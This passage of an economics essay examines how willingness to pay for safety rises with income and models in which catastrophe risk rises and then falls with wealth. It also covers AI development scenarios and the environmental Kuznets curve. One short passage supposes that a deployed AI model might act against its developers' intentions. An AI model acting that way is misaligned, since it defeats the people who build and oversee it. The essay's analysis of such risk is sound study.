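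Jobs also became much safer over those four decades, mostly because the same industries killed fewer workers. The extra pay for each remaining unit of danger rose, which Costa and Kahn take as strong evidence that the demand for safety had grown. It should have fallen if workers had simply got as much safety as they wanted. With only five dates, however, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1 for the lower estimate and from 1.3 to 2.1 for the higher one. When Costa and Kahn used the wages of the men in their sample instead of national output, the central estimates hardly changed, but one interval ran from just below zero to 3.

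Hammitt, Liu and Liu studied Taiwan, where growth was faster, using data on more than 10,000 workers a year from 1982 to 1997. The VSL rose fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and output per person grew about two and a half times. The death rate at work fell by half. The elasticity of the VSL was between 2.0 and 4.8 with respect to household earnings and between 1.3 and 3.0 with respect to output per person. The lower end of each range allows for the fall in risk.

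These figures may have little to do with how workers' preferences respond to income. A wage equation describes the jobs and wages that the market offers, and each worker picks one job. In Taiwan the offers changed as pay rose generally and the premium for danger grew, which can happen even if nobody values life more than before. Hammitt and colleagues give the example of new microelectronics firms that attract workers with good career prospects and also happen to be safe. Steelworks then have to pay more to keep their staff, and in the data the extra pay looks like compensation for danger.

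To separate the pay offered for risk from the risk workers chose, they first used each worker's age, sex, education and household to predict how risky a job the worker would take. They used that year's wage equation to calculate the VSL implied by that choice. They then pooled workers across years and examined how these VSLs varied with household income among people who faced the same risk. The elasticity fell to between 0.75 and 0.91 with their main method and between 0.65 and 0.73 with a simpler one. The three economists had titled a 2000 draft *Survival is a Luxury Good*, but they made the published title a question and now conclude that the elasticity is no larger than 1.

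The uncorrected figure is probably too high, but the corrected one may be too low because its wage equation assumes that, in any given year, an extra unit of risk raises every worker's pay by the same percentage. The estimate therefore can't use differences between workers in the same year to test whether richer workers would give up a larger percentage of their pay for safety. It has to rely on changes between years, and household incomes varied much less between years than between workers.

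Job choice can't explain every high estimate either. Hammitt and three co-authors surveyed residents of Chengdu, China, in 2005 and again in 2016, and the results imply an elasticity of 3.0. But attitudes toward risk may have changed over those 11 years, as Hammitt and Robinson suspect they did in the United States and Taiwan. Such a change would raise the VSL without being a wealth effect.

### Rich and poor people, rich and poor countries

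Comparisons at a single date mostly give lower figures. Surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents within one country often find elasticities between 0.1 and 0.4. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and put the elasticity at about 0.5 to 0.6.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) pooled 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 wage studies. The income elasticity of the VSL was 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. It was much higher where the VSL was low, which suggests that the elasticity falls as people grow richer. But the 13 other countries were mostly rich, and only India and Pakistan were well below that level.

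The surveys that Masterman and Viscusi collected cover more poor countries and show a similar pattern. The elasticity is about 1.0 where the VSL is below $2 million. Above that, it is 0.55 after controlling for factors such as the respondents' age and the size of the risk, and 0.85 without those controls. By the calculation without controls, people in countries with incomes below about $8,800 would pay 2.3 percent of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The share falls to 2 percent at an income of $20,000 and 1.7 percent at the American level of about $56,000, which is the opposite of what the first premise predicts.

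But an elasticity well below 1 cannot hold at every income. Hammitt and Robinson start from an American VSL of $6.3 million and apply different elasticities to sub-Saharan Africa, where the average income in 2007 was about $1,900. With an elasticity of 0.5, the average person there would pay 7 percent of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. This seems implausible for someone who struggles to afford food and could buy more safety in other ways for less money. An elasticity of 1.5 gives a more believable 0.3 percent. Safety may therefore be a luxury for very poor people, who must buy food first, but not at higher incomes.

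Some American evidence, however, puts the income elasticity above 1. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak compared workers at different points in the wage distribution and found that the elasticity also fell with income, from 2.24 near the bottom to 1.23 near the top.

The theory allows the elasticity to fall as people get richer, but in the previous section's formula it never drops below γ. If γ is 2, the elasticity should not fall to 0.55 at any level of wealth.

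### Kaplow's puzzle

Kaplow (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out this conflict between two bodies of research. Economists who study investment measure how strongly people avoid financial risk. In the standard model, γ measures this aversion, because people who get little benefit from extra money have little reason to gamble for it. Most of the recent estimates Kaplow cites are 2 or more, and some exceed 10.

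If those estimates are right, the elasticity of the VSL should also be above 2, but Viscusi and Aldy's figure was 0.5 to 0.6.

Kaplow tested several explanations and found none of them sufficient:

- **Bequests.** People who care about their heirs still get something from their money after death. This could lower the elasticity slightly, but risk aversion would usually remain a lower limit.
- **Misjudged risks.** Workers who underestimate danger accept too little pay for it, which lowers the VSL but not necessarily its elasticity. If richer workers are better informed, the measured elasticity would be too high, which makes the puzzle worse.
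- **Life insurance.** Insurance makes death less costly to a family, and richer people may hold more of it. But typical policies paid a few hundred thousand dollars at most, against a VSL of $4 million to $7 million.
- **Different people.** Investors are usually richer than the workers in wage studies. This would help only if risk aversion rose with wealth, and Kaplow found no strong evidence that it does.

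According to Hammitt and colleagues, Evans and Smith later questioned the theory itself by showing that the elasticity need not exceed risk aversion if people can change their working hours, or if consumption and work complement each other strongly enough. This removes the strict contradiction but doesn't establish which value of γ to use when the choice is between consumption and survival.

Trammell's argument about new products is another possible explanation, but it implies that elasticities should be higher between people than over time, and the uncorrected estimates are higher over time. New kinds of goods keep extra money useful as a society grows richer, so they would hold down an elasticity measured over decades. They would do much less to hold down an elasticity measured by comparing two people in the same year, because both can choose from the same goods.

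Whether the first premise holds depends largely on whether we rely on financial studies or on wage studies and surveys. If the average American values a life-year at six years' consumption, an elasticity of 0.55 implies a γ of only about 0.4. Financial studies may measure γ more precisely, but only the wage studies and surveys examine the relevant trade-off, between money and the risk of death, and they measure it badly.

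### What governments and patients actually pay

Regulators use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, so the official figures show how closely governments' valuations follow income. Masterman and Viscusi report that an Australian policy analysis used $2.7 million in 2014, while the Peruvian government used $1.6 million in 2006. Australia's income per person was almost ten times Peru's, but its VSL was only 1.7 times as high. American agencies used between $9.4 million and $9.7 million in 2016, although income per person was slightly lower in the United States than in Australia. In these comparisons, differences in method and policy matter at least as much as income.

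American agencies raise their estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) as incomes grow. In 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency's central assumption was an income elasticity of 0.40, which means a tenfold rise in income would multiply the official VSL by only about 2.5.

Health spending seems to offer better support for the first premise. It rose from 5.2 percent of total American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argue that this is what a society should do as it grows richer. In their simplest model, a planner divides income between health care, which lengthens life, and all other consumption. The best division satisfies:

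health spending ÷ other spending = (percentage gain in life expectancy from 1 percent more health spending) ÷ (percentage gain in the benefit of a year of life from 1 percent more consumption)

As people grow richer, the bottom of the right-hand fraction shrinks. In the previous section's example with γ = 2, it falls from 0.20 to 0.017 when consumption rises tenfold. The top also shrinks, because health care eventually has diminishing returns, but Hall and Jones estimate that it shrinks slowly. The share of income that should go to health therefore rises.

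With γ = 2, Hall and Jones's full model puts the best share for health spending above 30 percent by 2050, and other assumptions give 23 to 45 percent. These are the shares that would maximize welfare, not forecasts of what Americans will spend. They also depend heavily on γ, and the best share fell over time when Hall and Jones set γ just above 1. They took their main value of γ from research on saving, asset prices and labor supply, so the historical rise in health spending is consistent with their explanation but doesn't independently confirm that γ is high.

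They also estimate the cost of saving one more life through health care. For Americans in their early forties, it rose from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.9 million in 2000, after inflation, or 4.9 percent a year, about twice the growth rate of income per person. If the country was spending the right amount at both dates, the value of life grew about twice as fast as income. But if insurance led patients and doctors to use care that was worth less than it cost, the rising cost reflects growing waste.

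Insurance and new technology are the main rival explanations for the rising share of income spent on health. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and that companies develop such treatments partly because people value longer lives. They also doubt that American insurance is the main cause, since the share is growing in almost every advanced country, even though their health systems differ widely. Jones later found the same rise in every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that had data back to 1960.

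Evidence from individuals is less favorable. Within the United States, health spending rises much less than proportionally with a person's income. Hall and Jones suggest that insurance hides the effect by limiting what patients can choose. For their prediction that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises faster than income, they relied on Costa and Kahn's study and the 2000 draft on Taiwan, whose authors have since reversed their conclusion.

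Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tried to isolate the effect of income in *Income and Health Spending* (2013). When oil prices rise, incomes grow faster in the parts of the American South that have more oil, for reasons unrelated to health. They compared hospital spending across these areas and estimated an income elasticity of about 0.7. At that elasticity, rising incomes alone would have reduced health's share of spending.

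This is stronger causal evidence than a national trend, but a local oil boom doesn't change which treatments the whole country invents. If richer countries develop more medicine because their citizens value life more, the new treatments reach every area at once, so comparing areas misses much of the effect. The national trend has also weakened. The American share was more than 17 percent in 2013, according to Jones, and 17.6 percent in 2023, according to the federal health accounts, although incomes kept growing over that decade. Higher incomes probably explain part of the long rise in health spending, but the rise doesn't show that survival is a luxury.

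### What each elasticity would mean

The average American would pay 1.7 percent of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The table starts from this figure, with income rising tenfold and the elasticity held constant. The third column gives the γ that each elasticity implies today if a life-year is worth six years' consumption.

| Elasticity | Evidence | Implied γ | Share of income paid after the rise |
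|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Surveys in richer countries, other differences held constant | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.85 | The same surveys, without holding them constant | 0.7 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | Surveys in poorer countries | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | United States, 1940–1980, lower estimate | 1.3 | 5.4% |
| 1.7 | United States, 1940–1980, higher estimate | 1.5 | 8.6% |

The first premise holds only in the bottom two rows. In the other rows, spending on safety could still grow faster than income if many useful measures were too expensive before.

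For rich countries, most evidence points to an income elasticity below 1. Estimates that follow a population over time are the main exception, but they are also the most likely to be distorted by changes in attitudes and available jobs. No study covers a country ten times richer than the United States, so any figure for a society transformed by AI is an extrapolation.

In the growth models, an elasticity of 1 is not enough for long-term survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilization can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which for the average American corresponds to a VSL elasticity above about 1.2. Costa and Kahn's central estimates exceed that threshold, but most of the others do not.

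## Models in which catastrophe risk rises and then falls with wealth

The threshold of γ = 1 comes from models in which the danger to civilization rises as technology advances, then falls once society is rich enough to pay for safety, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner built the first of these models in 2020, and Trammell co-wrote the versions dated 2024 and December 2025. They argue that richer societies buy more safety and, more strongly, that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last.

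### Two kinds of research

In the 2020 model, scientists work on ideas that either raise consumption or make civilization safer, much as in Jones's two-sector model. But here everyone shares the danger, measured by a single hazard rate that rises with the output of consumption goods and falls with that of safety goods. While people are poor, they value consumption more than safety, and the hazard rate climbs. As they grow richer, the planner moves scientists into safety research, and the rate eventually declines.

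The risk may never decline if the economy becomes more dangerous simply by getting bigger, which Aschenbrenner calls a scale effect. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the square of consumption output and inversely proportional to safety output. If both outputs double, so does the hazard rate. To hold it steady, safety output has to grow twice as fast as consumption. The planner can move more scientists into safety research, but if the returns to research diminish rapidly, each additional scientist adds less. With a large scale effect and rapidly diminishing returns, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable.

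Under more moderate assumptions, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the odds of long-run survival, and even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm. The later versions reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which technology grows by itself and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety.

### How speed affects total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so a society at a given level faces the same annual danger however quickly it got there. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time.

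Suppose civilization has to pass through a range of technologies that carry a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year before it reaches safe ones. If the passage takes 100 years, it adds 0.2 to X, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the chance is under 10 percent. In general:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. A higher speed makes every term smaller.

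Such an acceleration would lower the risk of catastrophe over the whole future. People living through it might still reasonably think it was making them less safe, because they would reach the more dangerous technologies sooner and see the annual risk rise. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, since catastrophe is certain either way.

Stopping is the worst choice in this setting, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

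### Paying for safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the danger to fall. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology A grows at a constant rate g and also measures the most that society could consume. The planner allows people a fraction x of that amount:

C = A·x

Society gives up the rest, either through bans on dangerous kinds of production or by spending on safeguards such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

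δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the general level of danger, and the formula closely resembles one that the economist Nancy Stokey used for pollution.

The exponent α must be positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. This assumption matches the pessimists' view that technology has raised the risk so far and would keep raising it without a change in policy. The exponent β must be above 1, so spending on safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard, and giving up a second tenth removes another 17 percent.

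β must also be larger than α, or growth can't fund enough safety to offset the dangers it creates. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β

With consumption held steady, the hazard rate falls as technology advances only if the exponent on A is negative, meaning that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this condition rather than estimating it. Someone who thinks dangers grow faster than any affordable defense is rejecting that assumption, and nothing else in the model shows that they are wrong.

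### When the sacrifice begins

Giving up 1 percent of consumption has a cost proportional to C × u′(C), which equals C^(1−γ) for the utility function used here. It also cuts the hazard rate by β percent. That cut is worth an amount proportional to β × δ × v, where v is the discounted value of civilization's whole future. The planner therefore gives up nothing as long as:

C^(1−γ) > β·δ·v

With γ above 1, the left side shrinks as people grow richer. The right side grows, because new technology raises the hazard rate and the future becomes more valuable. The two sides meet at a date t*. From then on the planner keeps them equal by following this rule:

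x = (δ̄·β·A^(α+γ−1)·v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

The exponent on A reflects two reasons to sacrifice more consumption as technology advances. The α is there because more technology brings more danger, and the γ − 1 is there because richer people miss the lost consumption less.

The same balance determines whether civilization can last. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v does too, while C^(1−γ) shrinks toward zero. The hazard rate has to shrink with C^(1−γ), and it does so fast enough to keep total risk finite. If γ is below 1, v eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard rate settles at a constant.

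At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed. The period from year 1,000 to year 10,000 adds as much risk as the period from year 100 to year 1,000, and the total never stops growing.

### A simulated future

In their main simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, α to 1, β to 2, and both growth and the discount rate to 2 percent a year. The first year can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is the present. They choose the remaining parameters so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year and a life-year is worth four years' consumption.

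On these assumptions, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption today would cost society about twice what the added safety is worth. The planner therefore waits about 25 years, by which time the hazard rate is close to 0.18 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a society that makes no sacrifice until t* is unappealing. A different formula for the first few dollars of safety spending would remove this feature without changing the model's long-run behavior.

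After the peak, the hazard rate falls slowly. In the long run it declines by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A century from now, the planner gives up about 60 percent of potential consumption, which leaves people almost three times as rich as today instead of more than seven times.

In the model, the chance of avoiding a human-made existential catastrophe from today on is about 65 percent. This excludes natural extinction risks, which are probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. More than 90 percent of the remaining risk comes after the planner starts paying for safety, because the hazard rate stays close to its peak for so long.

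When society can consume ten times as much as today, the planner gives up about two-thirds of that potential consumption. Returning the hazard rate to today's level would require giving up slightly more, 68 percent, so the world becomes safer than it is now only at still higher levels of wealth.

Reaching advanced technology sooner still raises the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a sudden ten-year leap in technology, which multiplies A by 1.22. The hazard rate immediately rises by 22 percent, because the planner isn't yet sacrificing consumption for safety. But civilization skips ten years of exposure, which lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, a leap to ten times today's technology would raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 77 percent. The gain comes from skipping 115 years of danger,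 since the hazard rate on arrival would be no lower than today's.

Growth that continues forever can still be too slow to prevent catastrophe. With these parameters, if technology grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if that power were above 5, so linear growth would end in catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also compare growth with patience, because people who worry about the long-run future often argue for a lower discount rate. They find that a proportional rise in technology and an equal fall in the discount rate affect policy similarly. Their effects on danger differ more, because technology also adds danger. In the simulation, once the planner has begun to sacrifice, doubling technology cuts the hazard rate by only about 13 percent, while halving the discount rate roughly doubles v and cuts the hazard rate by about 43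 percent.

The simulation also depends on γ being 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the macroeconomic literature. Most wage studies and surveys imply a value below 1. With γ = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the hazard rate approaches 0.5 percent a year, which gives civilization an expected 200 years. A society that stopped at today's technology, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, could expect about 1,000 years, so growth shortens civilization's life expectancy in this case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can have this effect when γ is below 1.

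### Risk from discovery itself

The results so far concern state risk, which comes from the existence of a technology. If growth stopped for a thousand years, state risk would keep accumulating. Many people would expect the world to become safer once nobody was inventing anything dangerous, because they have in mind transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Transition risk also makes it hard to believe that a sudden leap to the end of technological progress would be safe, however safe the end state.

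*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A deployed model creates state risk because it might act against its developers' intentions, and each month of use gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger model with unknown properties creates a separate danger, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk and does not, by itself, change the danger of each advance.

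To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄·A^α·(dA/dt)^ζ·x^β

The exponent ζ describes how the danger changes when society runs several risky experiments at once. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, two experiments are as dangerous together as one after the other. Without a policy response, acceleration then has no effect on total transition risk, because society runs the same experiments, only sooner. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time makes them more dangerous, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each one, so acceleration raises total risk.

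The table shows the chance of catastrophe while technology advances tenfold, using invented numbers and assuming no safety policy. State risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk is also 0.1 percent a year when technology grows by 2 percent a year. Each 1 percent increase in technology carries the same transition risk.

| Growth of technology per year | State risk only | Both risks, ζ = 1 | Both risks, ζ = 2 |
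|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 11% | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 15% | 28% |
| 20% | 1% | 12% | 69% |

In the first two columns of risks, faster growth is always safer. With ζ = 2, the safest growth rate is 2 percent a year, and growth of 20 percent a year more than triples the danger. The safest rate depends on the relative size of the two risks. If transition risk at 2 percent growth were a hundredth as large, the safest rate would be 20 percent.

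A planner's response can make acceleration safer. Suppose society can run two experiments together or in successive years, and that halving the danger of either one means halving consumption for a year. If the experiments run together, halving consumption for one year halves the danger of both. This applies to safeguards that protect against any number of experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, but not to protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

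In the model, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 with the simulation's values. Before then, ζ has to be below 1. This stricter condition applies to an acceleration today, because in the simulation today's society has not yet begun the sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect ambiguous and say that their formula overstates how many safeguards can cover several experiments at once.

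The December 2025 version focuses on this trade-off. The 2024 abstract described how an acceleration changes the risk of catastrophe. In the newer abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimizes risk and criticize earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the risk-minimizing rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk.

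A passage from the new version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, is more cautious about speed. If running experiments faster makes them disproportionately dangerous, the risk-minimizing growth rate may be finite, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A growth rate can be well above zero and still be too high, as in the table's last column, so the model doesn't support, as a general rule, the essay's claim to executives that they can outrun danger but never wait it out.

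### Safeguards that don't speed up

The case for acceleration also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is A × x, but x now stands for policies and tools that improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5). Cumulative risk is then 2, so civilization has about a 14 percent chance of lasting forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard rate falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5). Cumulative risk is then infinite, so the faster growth reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero.

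Some safeguards probably take time to put in place no matter how fast technology advances. Treaties take years to negotiate, and regulators need time to learn what a technology does. Rapid AI progress might speed up safety research along with other work, but it would speed up lawmaking less.

Gan's scenario covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In one alternative, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats the original development path up to a year late. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet a fixed limit on monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The scenario relies on risk judgments by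 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, the delay helps because the laboratory gains safety knowledge before it builds the dangerous systems, an effect that a model with a single kind of technology can't capture.

The best time to spend on safety also differs between models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends little at first and more as society grows richer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, safety work should take its largest share relative to customer services early on, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. The model also leaves out the wealth effect, and its danger ends with the takeoff period, so society gains nothing by waiting to become richer.

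Andrew Leigh argued in the Australian Treasury lecture that asking whether growth in general is good or bad for survival is less useful than asking which technologies it consists of and how well institutions govern them. Firms earn more from dangerous capabilities than from defenses whose benefits spread to rivals and future generations, so an acceleration driven by profit is unlikely to be balanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could do more good than changing the speed of all research. Their result concerns the overall pace and doesn't imply that governments should welcome every new technology.

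### Whether the danger is temporary

In these models, humanity can have a long future only if today's danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all suggested that humanity is living through a temporary period of danger, or "time of perils." The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*.

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries on average, and removing all the danger from the present century adds only one. Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should therefore often place less value on reducing it. Reducing risk would regain its value if humanity were in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by a very long and safe future, but this argument requires showing that the danger will fall.

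Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that surprisingly few people have tried, and offer the Kuznets curve as a reason. Thorstad had already found the 2020 model unconvincing. In *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris (2023) reports the objection that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas technology plausibly drives the worst risks. For example, a society could consume modestly and still engineer a plague.

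The older approach, which links danger to what a society produces, can make sense because knowing how to build a nuclear weapon kills nobody until someone builds one. The newer model also addresses part of the objection because its hazard rate rises with technology itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this is enough.

But in their formula the planner can make any technology almost harmless by reducing x far enough. That assumption fits a risky industrial process, which a government can ban, much better than a published recipe for a pathogen, which a small group could use however much consumption everyone else gave up. For dangers of that kind, β may be low, and the model's optimistic result depends on β exceeding α. The Kuznets curve explains how a time of perils could end, but the case that ours will end depends on values of γ, α and β that nobody has established.

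### Rivals and late warnings

The planner in these models acts for all of humanity and knows the hazard rate. Without a planner, if society never gave up any consumption for safety, the simulated hazard rate would grow by 2 percent a year forever. The chance of catastrophe would reach one-half in about 130 years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain whatever the rate of growth.

Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, that governments could combine high consumption with very little danger if they had resolved their conflicts and understood the risks. Otherwise, Shulman argued, being rich wouldn't help much. For example, a country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however high its consumption is.

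*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sharpens this objection with a model of rivals racing to deploy advanced AI. A catastrophe harms every competitor, whoever causes it, so the same loss appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when each one decides when to deploy. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter them. Having more to lose doesn't affect the timing either, which removes the usual reason to expect wealth to make people cautious. Richer rivals would gain more from an agreement to slow down, but they would still have to reach one and enforce it.

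*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise objects that coordination may fail, and adds that people may recognize the risks too late. Timing is a serious problem if AI shortens the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated planner can wait 25 years before paying for safety because the hazard rate is still low and rises slowly. In Gan's scenario, the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months. The abstract of *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, concludes that current spending on AI safety is too small for the scale and urgency of the risk.

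Recognizing the risk of extinction might even weaken efforts to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner compare a selfish individual, a family line and a social planner. All three become more impatient when humanity might go extinct, because it makes sense to consume before that happens. The ordinary risk of death has a weaker effect, since people can partly offset it by having children who outlive them.

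The same effect applies to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, because v includes future years only if civilization survives to enjoy them. The effect is negligible at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent. But if people expected a permanent hazard rate of 5 percent a year, a steady stream of future benefits would be worth about 14 times one year's benefits instead of 50 times, and they would have much less reason to protect it. A short period of danger followed by safety would reduce the value far less, so people's willingness to pay for safety depends partly on whether they believe the danger will pass.

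Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result. They cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They reply that their result doesn't require policy to be optimal today. If society will eventually balance consumption against safety, faster growth makes it do so sooner, and slowing growth lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit.

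The reply is stronger when the problem is a slow government than when it is rivals who can't stop racing. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, it also isn't an argument against strict rules for dangerous technologies. In their simulation, growth makes society safer largely by bringing severe regulation sooner, so someone who favors the growth but opposes the regulation can't rely on their model.

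## Pollution and income: the environmental Kuznets curve

Nobody can check Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model against past existential catastrophes, because there have been none. Pollution is the closest historical test. Growth causes it, it harms people who never agreed to it, and a rich society can pay to reduce it. Governments have measured it for decades in countries with very different incomes. If wealth leads societies to control the dangers that growth creates, pollution should follow what economists call the environmental Kuznets curve, rising as poor countries industrialize and falling once they are rich.

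### A curve from a trade dispute

Around 1990, environmentalists who opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement warned that faster growth would damage Mexico's environment. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger replied in 1991 with measurements of air pollution from cities around the world. According to Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, they related pollution to national income per person with an equation that allowed for a curved relationship, and they controlled for the measuring site, the passage of time and the country's openness to trade.

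Sulfur dioxide and fine smoke rose with income up to about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, then fell. Larger suspended particles fell as income rose, even at low incomes. Mexico was then close to the turning point, so the results suggested that growth would soon make its air cleaner. In a 1995 paper that also covered rivers, Grossman and Krueger found that most pollutants peaked before income reached $8,000 per person, in 1985 dollars.

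The World Bank spread the idea in its 1992 development report, and the economist Wilfred Beckerman went further, arguing that getting rich was probably the only way for most countries to have a decent environment. But Shafik, whose research the Bank had used, found that carbon emissions and urban waste kept rising with income. The Bank also implied that growth would soon reduce some kinds of damage worldwide, because their turning points were near the world's average income. But Stern notes that most people earn less than the average, which a minority of high incomes pulls up. Even if the curve was right, most of the world was still at incomes where growth increases the damage.

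### Cleaning up once rich enough

Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, derived such a curve from people's preferences. Pollution has the same form as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate, with α set to 1:

P = A·x^β

Again, A is what society could produce and x is the fraction it keeps. A poor society keeps all its potential output and uses the dirtiest technology, so pollution grows as fast as output. Above a threshold of wealth, it starts to give up some output to use cleaner methods. Whether pollution then falls depends on γ.

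The table shows what happens when potential output rises to ten times the threshold, assuming β is 3 and every unit of pollution does the same harm.

| γ | Potential output given up | Consumption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 6.3 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 1 | 54% | 4.6 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 68% | 3.2 times as high | Down by 68% |

In all three rows, the society goes from giving up nothing to giving up more than a third of what it could consume, but only the society with γ above 1 ends up cleaner.

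That threshold depends on how hard it is to produce things without polluting. Stern reports a more general condition from the economists Pasten and Figueroa, in which pollution falls as an economy grows if:

γ > 1/σ

Here σ measures how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs, such as filters, better fuel or labor. Stokey's formula implies a σ of 1. If σ were 2, pollution would fall for any γ above 0.5. Most wage studies and surveys of the value of life imply a γ below 1, so a society with those preferences could still reduce pollution if clean methods were easy to adopt.

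Stern also objects to the idea of an income threshold below which societies do nothing, because developing countries have adopted environmental policies.

### Cleaning up because it gets cheaper

Pollution can also rise and fall without any luxury demand for clean air. Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, show this with a single person who has income M and splits it between consumption C and cleaning effort E. The person's utility is C − P, so the harm from a unit of pollution never changes. Each unit of consumption creates a unit of pollution, and cleaning removes some of it:

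P = C − C^a·E^b

If a + b is greater than 1, cleaning has economies of scale, because doubling both the mess and the cleaning effort removes more than twice as much mess. If a and b are both 0.6, the person spends half their income on cleaning, however much they earn. Pollution still peaks at an income of 0.8 and disappears at an income of 2, in the model's arbitrary units, so the curve comes entirely from the cleaning technology.

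Andreoni and Levinson compare this to sweeping a floor. If the dust is twice as thick and someone sweeps at the same speed for twice as long, they remove four times as much dust. At power stations, removing 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from high-sulfur coal cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 25-megawatt boiler and 0.8 cents for a 1,000-megawatt one, in 1980 dollars. Richer countries tend to have larger power plants and refineries, so they can clean up more cheaply.

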